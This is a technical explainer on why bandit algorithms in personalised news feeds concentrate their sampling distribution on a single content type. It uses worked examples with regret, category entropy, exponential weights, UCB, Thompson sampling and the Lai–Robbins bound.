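# Extreme personalization in bandit-driven news feeds: why the learned sampling distribution concentrates on one type of content

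## How a feed learns what to show, and the claim about one-sided feeds

A news feed is the list of stories that a website or app puts together for a reader each time they open it. On many sites, a program picks the stories, records which ones the reader clicks, and adjusts its next picks. Computer scientists often model this as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, which people used to call one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, can pull only one lever at a time, and has to find the best machine without wasting too many coins on the others. A *bandit algorithm* is a rule for repeatedly picking one option, receiving only that option's reward, and adjusting later picks.

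Such rules work well for publishers. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested one on more than 33 million recorded events from a news module on Yahoo!'s front page. It earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored who the reader was. In *Fair Personalization*, Celis and Vishnoi (2017) noted that a bandit algorithm puts nearly all its probability on a few options as it learns about a reader, and proposed that this is why some feeds end up showing a single type of content.

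### One round of the model

Take one reader and three types of story: politics, sport and science. Suppose the reader clicks on 12% of the sport stories that appear in the feed, 8% of the politics stories and 5% of the science stories. The algorithm starts without these numbers. In Celis and Vishnoi's model a round goes like this:

1. The reader opens the feed, and the algorithm receives the *context*, which is whatever information about the reader it can use. For news, the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) mentions past activity, demographics and location.
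2. The algorithm draws one *arm*, meaning one of the options it can pick. The draw follows the *sampling distribution* $p^t$, which gives each arm a probability for this context at time $t$.
3. The reader clicks or doesn't. This feedback is the *reward*: 1 for a click, 0 for none. (Purchases or viewing time can serve too, on a scale from 0 to 1.)
4. The algorithm updates the sampling distribution, using the context, the arm and the reward.

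A real feed shows many stories at once, which the model represents as repeated draws that fill the screen as the reader scrolls.

The model does not specify an update rule. In a simple example of one, each click moves a tenth of every other type's probability to the type that was clicked, and nothing changes without a click. Starting from one third each, a click on a sport story moves the distribution to 40% sport, 30% politics and 30% science. A second click on sport makes it 46%, 27% and 27%. Sport now comes up more often, so it also has more chances to get the next click. Meanwhile, the algorithm gets no feedback on stories it did not show, as Li and colleagues emphasize. If it shows a reader a sport story, it gets no sign that the reader would have loved that day's science story.

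In this example each *content type* is one arm. Celis and Vishnoi instead treat each piece of content as an arm and sort the arms into groups, such as Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning news. The probability of showing a type is then the sum of the probabilities of the articles in it. *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018), a demonstration by the same research group, links articles to types by treating a click on a liberal article as a sign that the user wants more liberal articles.

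The yardstick for a bandit algorithm is *regret*, the reward it loses compared with always picking the best arm. For a single reader with fixed tastes, the expected regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a} p_a^t \, \Delta_a ,$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the *click gap*, the difference in average reward between the reader's best-liked type and type $a$. The gap here is 4 percentage points for politics and 7 for science. Over 1,000 draws, an all-sport feed earns 120 clicks on average. An even mix of the three types earns about 83, so its regret is about 37 clicks. With 90% sport and 5% each of the others, regret falls to 5.5.

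This formula gives no value to variety. Showing a science story lowers expected clicks by 0.07, and the only reason to show one is to find out whether the reader likes science. Choosing an arm to learn about it, even though another looks better, is called *exploration*. The simplest version, which Li and colleagues describe as ε-greedy, picks the arm with the best click record most of the time and a random arm in a small fraction ε of rounds. With ε at 10% and three types, the leading type gets 93.3% of the draws and the others get 3.3% each. Li and colleagues' own algorithm, LinUCB, explores without randomness. It adds a bonus to each article's estimated click rate, with larger bonuses for less certain estimates, and shows the article with the highest total. Since it gives one article all the probability in each round, the useful measure for algorithms of this kind is each type's share over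 many rounds.

A single context may also pool many people. Celis and Vishnoi expect few contexts, since theirs describe sensitive attributes such as gender or race, and the feedback comes from similar users. Suppose 60 sport fans and 40 science fans share a context, and each group clicks on 30% of the stories it favours and 10% of the rest. Sport then has an average click rate of 22% and science 18%. An algorithm that settles on sport minimizes regret for the pool, but it gives the science fans a one-sided feed of sport even though they prefer science.

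### Measuring how one-sided a feed is

*Concentration* is the movement of nearly all the probability onto one or a few arms, after which the distribution is *sparse*. The obvious measure is the share of the most frequent type. It ignores how the rest of the feed divides up, so researchers often add *category entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of type $i$. It is zero when every item belongs to one type and highest when all types are equally frequent. For a feed with shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, the large type contributes $0.9 \times 0.152 = 0.137$ and each small one $0.05 \times 4.322 = 0.216$, which makes 0.57 bits. The maximum for three types is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Dividing by that maximum puts the measure on a scale from 0 to 1.

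| Sport / politics / science | Top type's share | Entropy (bits) | Entropy ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even thirds | 33% | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 48 / 32 / 20 | 48% | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 90% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The second row is a feed that shows each type of content in proportion to the reader's click rates of 12, 8 and 5%. The reader's tastes are broad by this measure, at 0.95 out of 1, yet the feed with the least regret scores zero. In the bandit model, even a mild preference is enough to make the feed one-sided.

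Entropy can be computed for each user or for everyone's recommendations pooled together, and pooling can hide narrow feeds. If three readers each see only one type of content, different for each reader, the pooled entropy is 1.00, the maximum, while each reader's entropy is zero. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (Wang, Huang and Sang, 2025) computes the entropy of each user's recommendation list and then averages over users. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) reports pooled figures from six months of logs of a mobile news app. The recommendations had an entropy of 0.84 of the maximum, with 37% in the top category. Those figures do not rule out narrow feeds for individual users.

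Park also divides by the maximum for only the types that appear. A 90/5/5 feed then scores 0.36 and a 90/10/0 feed scores 0.47, so dropping science makes the feed look more even. Dividing by the maximum for all the types on offer avoids this by lowering the 90/10/0 feed's score to 0.30.

Small samples can also make users' interests look narrower than they are. Someone who clicked twice cannot have clicked on more than two categories. Most of the apparent narrowing in Park's data came from this effect. The average user's clicks had an entropy 0.288 lower than the user's recommendations, but when Park compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks, the gap shrank to 0.032 among users with at least five clicks and to about 0.01 among those with at least ten.

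### The claim and its three parts

Celis and Vishnoi (2017) wrote that the probability distributions "become sparse" as the algorithm learns about a user, and proposed that "this is what leads to extreme personalization", meaning feeds that skew entirely to a single type of content. In a longer version, *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018) wrote that the distributions "tend to become sparse" and called the link to one-sided feeds "the hypothesis". Neither paper tests this claim on a live feed. It motivates their theorems and experiments, which concern algorithms that limit the sampling distribution. The same four authors continued that work in a peer-reviewed conference paper, *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2019).

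The hypothesis bundles three statements, and one can accept some without the others.

The claim that the sampling distribution becomes sparse is about algorithms, so it can be proved or disproved mathematically once the assumptions are stated. Both papers assert outright elsewhere that the distribution converges to the arm with the best expected reward for each context.

In the model, the feed consists of draws from the distribution, so it narrows as the distribution concentrates. At 90/5/5, about 35% of ten-story screens contain only the top type ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). The reasoning has a small gap, though, because "sparse" in the papers means that the probability sits on a small subset of articles, which may be of different types. Ten articles out of a thousand could hold all the probability and still include four on sport, three on politics and three on science. The feed narrows to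 a single type only if the distribution ends on a single article or the favoured articles happen to be of the same type. Outside the model, it also matters whether the platform shows the draws unaltered.

The claim that this mechanism explains the one-sided feeds people report needs evidence that mathematics cannot supply. The feeds must be one-sided, and the learning rule must be the cause, rather than the accounts a reader follows or what the reader looks for. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) notes that falling diversity may reflect users' own preferences and behaviour, so a diversity score alone does not identify a cause. In its simulation, diversity fell more slowly with one algorithm and more positively behaving users than with another algorithm and ordinary users. The paper takes this as a sign that behaviour can matter more than the choice of algorithm. The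 comparison changes both the algorithm and the behaviour, so it only weakly supports that conclusion, but the point about diversity scores does not depend on it.

### Narrow feeds, changed tastes and changed opinions

The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the popular name for a one-sided feed, "filter bubble". In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser used the term for the "unique universe of information for each of us" that prediction engines create, and stressed that each person is alone in the bubble, cannot see it and did not choose to enter it. In an interview that year, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser added that the bubble holds "the things that most compel you to click", which is very nearly what a bandit algorithm learns to show when clicks are its reward.

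Later researchers used the term in different senses. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, analysed 40 empirical studies and found that some measured what the system recommends, some what users click on, and some what users prefer. A study that finds a bubble therefore may not contradict one that finds none. The bandit claim concerns the narrowing of what a system shows a user, whether or not the user's views change. Michiels and colleagues, quoted in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025), similarly define a filter bubble as a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, resulting from choices on the recommending side.

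A *preference shift* is a change in what the user likes, caused by what the feed showed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) distinguish a "filter bubble", where the content is limited, from an "echo chamber", where repeated exposure strengthens or weakens the user's interests. Celis and Vishnoi's model has no preference shift. The rewards in every round come from the same unknown distribution, whatever the feed showed before, so the reader would still click on 5% of science stories after ten thousand sport stories. Detecting a shift in real people requires a comparison that a feed's logs don't supply. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes judging changes in users' preferences against how those preferences would have changed without the recommender.

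Engagement with political content also doesn't establish a change in political opinion, because people read things they disagree with. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue for measuring separately what the system shows, what people engage with and what they think. They cite a finding that visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo! News to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. An algorithm that counts those visits as reward would serve more of the *Times*, but this would not show that the readers had become liberals.

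The bandit papers themselves blur this distinction by using "polarization" for both feeds and beliefs. Kapoor and colleagues write that many content delivery engines "polarize completely", meaning that each user gets a very narrow range of content. Their next sentence warns that this can lead to polarization of people's beliefs. Their prototype can show only the first kind, because it records clicks and the mix of articles but doesn't measure beliefs. Its unrestricted feed can move toward the user's clicks until every article is liberal or every article is conservative.

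## Why the distribution ends on one type

A bandit algorithm that learns from clicks tries to maximize expected reward. For a single draw, the expected reward is a weighted average of the reader's click rates, with the sampling distribution as the weights:

$$\text{expected reward} = \sum_a p_a \, \mu_a ,$$

where $\mu_a$ is the click rate on type $a$. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term only when all the weight sits there. Take a reader who clicks on 12% of politics stories and 10% of sport stories. Per 1,000 draws, an even mix earns 110 clicks, a 90/10 mix in favour of politics earns 118, and politics alone earns 120. Replacing a sport story with a politics story gains 0.02 clicks on average, however much politics the feed already contains. By this measure politics alone serves the reader best, and the same would hold if the reader clicked on 11.9%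 of the sport stories. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, put it formally: if no two arms have the same average reward, the optimal distribution gives the best arm probability 1 and every other arm 0.

The result depends on expected reward being linear in the probabilities, and it disappears when the objective is nonlinear. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse an algorithm that adds a bonus for the entropy of its distribution to the ordinary reward. The best distribution is then a mix in which each type's share is proportional to $e^{\mu_a/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\tau = 0.02$, the reader above would permanently get 73% politics and 27% sport.

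Without such a bonus, low regret is enough to narrow the feed. Regret is the sum of the click gaps of the weaker types that the feed shows, so if regret per round falls towards zero, the average share of every type with a positive gap must too. This proves that, for a reader with fixed tastes and one favourite type, the distribution becomes sparse on average over the rounds.

The proof gives little information about how quickly the feed narrows, though. For Exp3, a bandit algorithm described below, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* gives an upper limit on expected regret of $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$ for $K$ arms and $T$ rounds. With two types and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 167 clicks. An even mix would lose only 100 clicks with this reader, so a feed that has not narrowed at all could still be within the limit. Over a million rounds, the limit is 1,665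 clicks, and sport can take up at most 8% of the feed.

### The path under exponential weights

*Exponential weights* is a learning rule whose whole path can be worked out by hand. It keeps one score per type. Each round, it adds the type's click rate times a small constant, the *step size* $\eta$, to the score and sets the type's share in proportion to $e^{\text{score}}$.

Suppose there are two types, and let $p$ be the share of the better-liked one and $\Delta$ the click gap. After one round the share is

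$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\eta\mu_1}}{p\,e^{\eta\mu_1} + (1-p)\,e^{\eta\mu_2}} .$$

For a small step size, $e^{x}$ is close to $1+x$. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, use this to show that each type's share changes by about the step size, times its current share, times the difference between its own reward and the average reward of the whole mix. With two types, the better one beats the average by $\mu_1 - [p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_2] = (1-p)\Delta$. This gives

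$$p' - p \approx \eta \, p(1-p) \, \Delta .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at an even split and is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. The sampling distribution therefore changes fastest while the feed is still mixed, and it stops changing only when one type makes up the whole feed.

Dividing the two shares cancels the denominator, so the logarithm of their ratio rises by exactly $\eta\Delta$ in every round. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) also uses this derivation. If a reader clicks on 20% of politics stories and 10% of sport stories, and the step size is 0.1, the log-ratio starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 per round. After 100 rounds it reaches 1, which gives a politics share of $e/(1+e)$, or 73%. The share is 95% after 300 rounds and 99% after 500. For the reader with rates of 12% and 10%, the log-ratio rises one fifth as fast,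 so politics reaches the same shares after 500, 1,500 and 2,500 rounds.

With three types, the middle one can gain share before losing it. If the click rates are 12%, 10% and 5% and the shares start even, the average click rate is 9%, so the 10% type grows at first. As the 12% type takes over, the average rises past 10%, and the 10% type then shrinks too.

The click-by-click rule from the earlier numerical example, in which a click moves a tenth of every other type's probability to the clicked type, has the same expected step. The reader clicks on the better type with probability $p\mu_1$, which raises $p$ by $\alpha(1-p)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction moved. The reader clicks on the other type with probability $(1-p)\mu_2$, which lowers $p$ by $\alpha p$. The average change is therefore $\alpha\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$. Psychologists developed this rule, called linear reward-inaction, as a model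 of learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that it ends on a single arm with probability 1, though it may be the wrong one by chance. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) finds that under a closely related rule, Cross learning, the expected change is also largest for undecided learners, and a learner's probability stops changing once it reaches 0 or 1.

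### When only the displayed story gives feedback

Exponential weights, as described above, requires the click rates of both types in every round, but a feed records clicks only for the story it displayed. Exp3 therefore divides each observed reward by the probability of picking that arm and counts zero for all the others. Suppose sport has a share of 20% and a click rate of 10%. A click on sport happens in 2% of rounds and counts as 1/0.2 = 5, so the average is 0.1, the true click rate. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), which works with losses instead of rewards, shows that such estimates are correct on average for every arm. The log-ratio therefore still rises by $\eta\Delta$ per round in expectation.

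Individual runs stray far from that average. When sport is 1% of the feed, a single click on it counts as 100 clicks. At a step size of 0.1, that adds 10 to sport's score, enough to turn a feed with 99% politics into one with more than 99% sport. The path of 73%, 95% and 99% leaves out this noise.

Two standard remedies slow or limit concentration. The first is a smaller step. For two types and 10,000 rounds, the tuned value in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* is about 0.008. With that step, the noise-free path for the reader with rates of 12% and 10% reaches only 84% politics by the end. The second remedy is to mix in some uniform exploration. *Collaborative Spatial Reuse in Wireless Networks via Selfish Multi-Armed Bandits* (2017), which applies this to choosing radio settings, sets each arm's probability to $(1-\gamma)$ times its share of the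 weights, plus $\gamma/K$, so no arm can fall below $\gamma/K$.

The learning rule also affects the speed. *Softmax policy gradient*, a method that underlies much of modern reinforcement learning, also turns scores into shares with exponentials, but it adjusts each score in proportion to the type's current share, so a rare type's score hardly changes. Mei and colleagues prove that the gap between the expected reward and its maximum shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, and no faster, even when the algorithm uses the true average rewards. With equal starting shares, a step size of 0.1 and click rates of 20% and 10%, the better type takes about 5,400 rounds to reach a 99% share under softmax policy gradient, compared with about 460 under exponential weights.

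Lin and colleagues study the same method when the algorithm describes arms by a few features instead of giving each arm its own score, as systems with many items have to do. In one of their examples, four arms have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and no weighting of the features ranks them correctly. From some starting points, the method misses the best arm, but the distribution still settles on a single arm, the one with a reward of 8. A correct ranking is not always enough to reach the best arm. In another example, the features reproduce the rewards of 12, 8 and 4 exactly, and the method still misses the best arm from some starting points. Lin and colleagues prove that the method reaches the best arm with any constant step size when the features preserve the ranking and meet further conditions.

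### Three algorithms that estimate click rates

Many bandit algorithms adjust shares only indirectly. They record the results for each type, estimate its click rate, and use the estimates to choose what to show next. The weaker type becomes rarer for a different reason in each of the three best-known designs.

*Epsilon-greedy* shows a random type in a fraction ε of rounds and the type with the best click record in the rest. It stores display and click counts for each type and updates them for the chosen type after each round. Once the estimated click rates rank the types correctly, weaker types appear only in the random rounds. With $k$ types, these rounds give each type a probability of at least $\varepsilon/k$ in every round. If ε is 10%, this minimum is 5% each for two types and 1% each for ten. A drawback, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, is that the random picks are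 no more likely to go to a promising alternative than to a hopeless one.

A fixed ε therefore never produces a fully sparse distribution. Its regret also keeps growing, though the loss is small when click rates are close. For the reader with rates of 12% and 10%, showing sport 5% of the time would lose one click per 1,000 displays. Designers who want to avoid this loss let ε shrink over time. Celis and colleagues do this in one of their algorithms, where ε eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$. Without the limits they add, the number of random picks over $T$ rounds then grows only in proportion to $\log T$, so no type keeps a guaranteed minimum share of the feed.

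*UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, is the family to which Li and colleagues' LinUCB belongs. It stores the same two numbers and shows the type with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the observed click rate plus the bonus for uncertainty. In a form that Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the distribution with largest mean*, describe, the bonus for clicks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{2N_a}} ,$$

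where $N_a$ is the number of times type $a$ has appeared so far. Suppose that after 2,000 rounds politics has 1,500 displays and a click rate of 12%, and sport has 500 displays and 10%. The bonuses are 5.0 and 8.7 percentage points, so sport leads by 18.7 to 17.0 and gets the next display. It keeps getting displays until its count reaches about 770, when its bonus has shrunk enough for politics to draw level.

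The bonus of a neglected type grows back, but only with the logarithm of time. If sport's count doubles, $\ln t$ must also double to restore the bonus to its earlier size, so the number of rounds must be squared. Sport never disappears for good, but the intervals between its appearances keep getting longer.

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, records the clicks and non-clicks for each type of content. From these it computes a probability distribution over each type's possible click rates, which narrows as data accumulate. (If all rates are equally plausible at the start, this is a Beta distribution.) In each round the algorithm draws one click rate at random from each type's distribution, shows the type with the highest draw, and updates that type's record. The probability of showing a type therefore equals the probability, given the data, that it has the highest click rate.

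Suppose politics and sport have been displayed equally often, with observed click rates of exactly 12% and 10%. After 100 displays each, sport has the higher sampled click rate in about 33% of draws. This falls to about 8% after 1,000 displays each, and to about three in a million after 10,000 each. Sport stays in the feed only because of uncertainty about which type is better, and each display reduces that uncertainty.

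### How often a weaker type has to appear

An algorithm that stopped showing sport after ten displays would concentrate very quickly, but for some readers it would settle on the wrong type. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how much exploration is unavoidable. Their bound applies to every algorithm whose regret stays small for every possible set of click rates, in the sense of growing more slowly than any power of $T$. Over a large number of rounds $T$, such an algorithm must show a weaker type on average at least about

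$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a, \mu^*)}$$

times, where $\mu^*$ is the best type's click rate. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL, measures how hard it is to tell the two click rates apart, with small values for rates that look alike:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a,\mu^*) = \mu_a \ln\frac{\mu_a}{\mu^*} + (1-\mu_a)\ln\frac{1-\mu_a}{1-\mu^*} .$$

The reasoning, which Kaufmann and Garivier condense into a few lines, compares two readers. The first clicks on 12% of politics stories and 10% of sport stories. The second is identical except for clicking on slightly more than 12% of sport stories. A good algorithm has to show sport rarely to the first reader and nearly always to the second, but it can tell them apart only by their clicks on sport. Each display of sport supplies KL units of evidence on average. To keep regret low for both readers, the probability of confusing them has to fall to roughly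 $1/T$, which takes $\ln T$ units. Dividing $\ln T$ by KL gives the number of times the algorithm has to show sport.

If the two types have click rates of 20% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.0367. The weaker type then gets roughly 190 of the first 1,000 displays and 250 of the first 10,000, so its share falls from 19% to 2.5%. If the rates are 12% and 10%, the gap is five times smaller, but the KL divergence is about 18 times smaller, at 0.00199. The weaker type then gets about 4,600 of the first 10,000 displays, nearly half, and about 6,900 of the first million, or 0.7%.

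These leading-order approximations keep only the term that dominates when $T$ is very large. For click rates of 12% and 10% over 1,000 rounds, the formula gives about 3,500 displays, which is more than the number of rounds. The last column gives display counts calculated for UCB, to give a sense of the error at ordinary run lengths. The calculation assumes that the observed click rates always equal the true ones. UCB would then keep the two optimistic estimates nearly level, so the display counts are found by setting the estimates equal.

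| Click rates | Rounds | Weaker type's displays, $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}$ | Weaker type's displays, UCB without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 1,000 | 190 | 130 |
| 20% and 10% | 10,000 | 250 | 310 |
| 12% and 10% | 1,000 | formula fails | 380 |
| 12% and 10% | 10,000 | 4,600 | 2,300 |
| 12% and 10% | 1,000,000 | 6,900 | 13,500 |

For the close pair at 10,000 rounds, the formula overstates UCB's displays of the weaker type by a factor of two. At a million rounds it understates them by about the same factor, because this version of UCB allows for more noise than there is in clicks at such low rates. Kaufmann and Garivier describe a refinement, kl-UCB, that matches the Lai–Robbins rate exactly in the long run. In both columns, the weaker type still takes up a large part of the feed after 10,000 rounds and about 1% or less after a million.

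Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, distinguish three phases: a first phase in which the algorithm picks all arms about equally often, a transition in which differences become visible, and a final phase in which new draws merely confirm the ranking. The logarithmic formula describes only the final phase, which they say "may often be out of reach in applications", especially with many arms. They ran Thompson sampling 500 times on six arms with rewards like real click rates, from 5% down to 0.5%. Its average regret stayed below the lower bound unless $T$ was extremely large. This does not contradict the bound, which applies only in the limit, but the formula can overstate how much variety a reader with mild preferences gets in the first 10,000 displays.

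They also prove a guarantee that holds from the first round. If an algorithm gives the best arm at least an even share on average, a weaker arm keeps at least half of an even share up to round $1/(8\,\mathrm{KL})$. For 12% and 10%, sport therefore makes up at least a quarter of the first 62 displays on average. For 20% and 10%, the guarantee ends after three displays. The guarantee therefore ensures variety only for a short period, and the slow narrowing in the table comes mostly from how particular algorithms behave.

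The Lai–Robbins bound concerns an average over many runs, which a few unusual runs can dominate. Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling*, asks what happens in a typical run. The result covers Gaussian Thompson sampling, a version that draws its plausible values from normal distributions and assumes the same noise level $\sigma$ for every arm. As $T$ grows, the number of times the algorithm picks a weaker arm, divided by

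$$\frac{2\sigma^2 \ln T}{\Delta_a^2} ,$$

tends to 1 in probability. In this version, the typical count follows the Lai–Robbins rate for normally distributed rewards.

A rough argument leads to Han's formula. After many rounds the algorithm has a precise estimate for the best arm, so it picks a weaker arm roughly when the random draw for that arm exceeds the best arm's average. After $n$ picks of the weaker arm, this requires a normal variable to land more than $\sqrt{n}\,\Delta_a/\sigma$ standard deviations above its mean, which has probability of approximately $e^{-n\Delta_a^2/2\sigma^2}$. The wait for the next pick therefore grows exponentially with the number of earlier picks. Setting the probability equal to $1/T$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

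Clicks don't quite fit the assumptions, because a 12% click rate has slightly more variance than a 10% one, but the two formulas still agree closely. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, about right for these rates, Han's formula gives $500 \ln T$ and the Lai–Robbins formula gives $502 \ln T$. This agreement depends on the sampling distribution being normal. Han shows that with other sampling distributions, the typical count of a weaker arm can grow arbitrarily slowly. With such an algorithm, most readers' feeds can be much narrower than the Lai–Robbins formula implies.

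### One reader's clicks and pooled clicks

Individual readers produce limited data. Someone who sees 30 stories a day reaches 10,000 displays after 11 months and a million after 91 years. With click rates of 20% for politics and 10% for sport, a feed that learns from this reader alone would be nearly all politics within the year. With rates of 12% and 10%, it would still contain 23% sport by the UCB calculation. A reader with mild preferences may never supply enough clicks for the distribution to concentrate, even though the best distribution in theory is just as one-sided.

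Having many arms makes the problem worse. If every article is an arm, the first phase has to cover thousands of articles, and most of them are out of date before the algorithm has learned much about them. An algorithm that learns about types of content, or shares information between articles through their features, has far less to learn.

Pooling similar readers in one context, as the model of Celis and colleagues does, removes most of the delay. Suppose 1,000 readers with rates of 12% and 10% share one context. Together they reach a million displays in about a month, and the UCB calculation gives sport 13,500 of them, or 13 to 14 of each reader's 1,000. If the algorithm had learned from one reader alone, it would have shown that reader about 380 sport stories.

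The speed-up is smaller when the readers in the pool differ. In the earlier example of 60 sport fans and 40 science fans, each reader's rates for the two types are 20 percentage points apart, but the pooled rates of 22% and 18% are only 4 points apart. By the Lai–Robbins formula, telling the pooled rates apart takes 24 times as many displays of the weaker type for the same $T$. The pool has 100 times as many displays, so its feed still narrows faster, but it narrows toward sport, which the science fans like less. After 1,000 displays per reader, the pooled feed has shown each reader about 24 science stories, whereas separate feeds would have shown each reader about 59 stories of the type they like less.

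In the model, a reader's own clicks are enough to make the feed one-sided within a realistic time if the reader has strong preferences. For other readers, this happens mainly when the algorithm learns from people like them, and the feed then reflects the group's average taste rather than the reader's own.

### What the argument assumes

The formulas above assume that the reader's tastes are fixed. Each treats $\mu_a$ as a constant, so old clicks remain good evidence and the algorithm can safely explore less. If tastes change, either on their own or because the reader gets bored with what the feed shows, the best type can change too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the algorithm must then keep exploring, or it would miss the change. The argument also assumes that one type is strictly the best. If two types tie for best, neither has a click gap, and the feed's split between them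 depends on chance.

The set of types is also fixed. This assumption is reasonable for broad types such as sport and politics, but poor for individual articles. A news site replaces its articles every day, and each new one would be an arm that starts without data and needs its own period of exploration.

Finally, the algorithm counts reward item by item, and each story's chance of a click does not depend on the stories around it. The straight-line objective depends on this. Consider a reader who is in the mood for politics on 60% of days and for sport on the other 40%, and who clicks on each story of the day's favoured type with a probability of 20% and on nothing else. A politics story has a 12% chance of a click and a sport story 8%, so showing only politics maximizes clicks. Suppose the platform instead wants at least one click on each screen of ten stories, perhaps because readers who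 find nothing to click on leave. An all-politics screen gets at least one click 54% of the time, while a screen with five stories of each type does so 67% of the time, so the mixed feed is better for the same reader when reward is counted this way.

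## When chance decides which type wins

Suppose a reader clicks on 10% of politics stories and 10% of sport stories. Every mix of the two gets the same number of clicks on average, so the mix the reader sees depends on the learning rule and on which stories happened to get the first clicks. Luck also matters when one type has a slightly higher click rate but the other happens to get more of the early clicks.

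### Why an unlucky start lasts

Suppose the feed has shown this reader 20 stories of each type, and the reader clicked on four politics stories and one sport story. About 18% of readers with these tastes would click on at least three more stories of one type than of the other. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each type and shows the type with the highest draw, now picks politics about 91% of the time. If that split lasted for the next 100 displays, the reader would see 91 politics stories and 9 sport stories, and would click on about nine politics stories and one sport story. The observed click rate for politics would fall from 20% to 12%, close to its true value, while the rate for sport would rise only from 5% to 7%.

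The algorithm corrects an overestimated click rate faster than an underestimated one because it gets feedback only on what it shows. It often shows a type with an inflated rate, so new feedback soon corrects the estimate, but it rarely shows a type whose rate is low by bad luck, so that error can last a long time.

UCB corrects this error sooner because its bonus depends on how often each type has appeared. With the bonus formula from the previous section, UCB would show about 20 more politics stories if the reader kept clicking at the true rate. The bonus for politics would then be small enough for UCB to show sport next, despite sport's worse record.

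### Equally good types under UCB and Thompson sampling

Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, proved that the two algorithms treat ties differently. Their version of UCB adds a bonus of $\sqrt{\rho \ln t / N_a}$, where $\rho$ is an exploration coefficient and $N_a$ is the arm's display count. If $\rho$ is greater than 1, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two arms have the same average reward, each arm's share converges in probability to one half. With more arms and a large enough $\rho$, the tied best arms end up with equal shares.

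This happens because the bonus eventually outgrows the noise. Random errors in an observed click rate are at most of order $\sqrt{\ln\ln t / N_a}$, so after enough rounds the display counts, rather than lucky clicks, determine which type comes next. This can take very many rounds, because the ratio of noise to bonus, $\sqrt{\ln\ln t/\ln t}$, falls only from 0.49 to 0.44 between 10,000 and a million rounds. Kalvit and Zeevi suspect that this slowness led to a folk conjecture that UCB's split never settles. They had already disproved the conjecture in *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits* (2021).

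The theorem also covers small click gaps. After $n$ rounds, the better arm's share $\lambda$ is close to the solution of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\lambda}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}} = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{\rho \ln n}} .$$

Setting UCB's two optimistic estimates equal gives the same equation, so the theorem supports the noise-free calculation in the previous section. That calculation used $\rho = 1/2$, which the theorem doesn't cover, but Kalvit and Zeevi expect the result to hold for smaller values too. With the standard $\rho = 2$ and click rates of 12% and 10%, the better type has about 65% of the feed after 10,000 displays. So under UCB, a mild preference produces a mild and fairly predictable skew for quite a long time.

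Kalvit and Zeevi have exact results for Thompson sampling with two equally good arms only at the two extremes. Their version starts by treating all click rates as equally plausible. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of politics and sport stories shown so far.

- If the reader never clicks on anything, the next story is about politics with probability $(n_2+1)/(n_1+n_2+2)$. Every display without a click lowers that type's estimate, so the type that has appeared less becomes more likely, and the split converges to one half.
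- If the reader clicks on everything, the probability is $(n_1+1)/(n_1+n_2+2)$. After eight politics stories and two sport stories, politics has a 75% chance of coming next. Every split is then equally likely, however long the run, so 20% of such readers would have a feed with more than 90% of one type.

Real click rates lie between these extremes. Kalvit and Zeevi have no theorem for this range, but their simulations suggest that the possible splits spread out quickly as the click rate rises above zero.

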